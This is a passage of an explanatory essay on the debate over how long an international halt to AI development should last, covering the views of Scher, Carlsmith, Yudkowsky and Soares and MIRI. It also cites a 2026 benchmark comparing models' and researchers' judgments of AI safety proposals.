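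Scher and colleagues think five years might help but not be enough. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend one that is about to expire. Part of the disagreement is about who would do the safety research. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do most of it, which could make a few years very productive. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade.

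There is some evidence on the first plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and asked models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing. Together with TasteVal, this suggests that AI is currently better at speeding up AI development than at judging which safety work is worth doing, which supports MIRI's doubts about a short halt. This is one benchmark, though, and models that can't choose well between proposals might still do most of the work on the ones people choose.

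Carlsmith's sharpest criticism is that some advocates would continue a halt until there was a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, even if the remaining AI risk were already smaller than the other dangers people faced while waiting. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending a halt, which include an established consensus and a long record of success, come close to that. Its draft already has a review every three years. If each review had to estimate how much the AI risk had fallen since the last one and compare that with the risks of waiting, governments would have a reason to end or continue the halt that both sides could accept.
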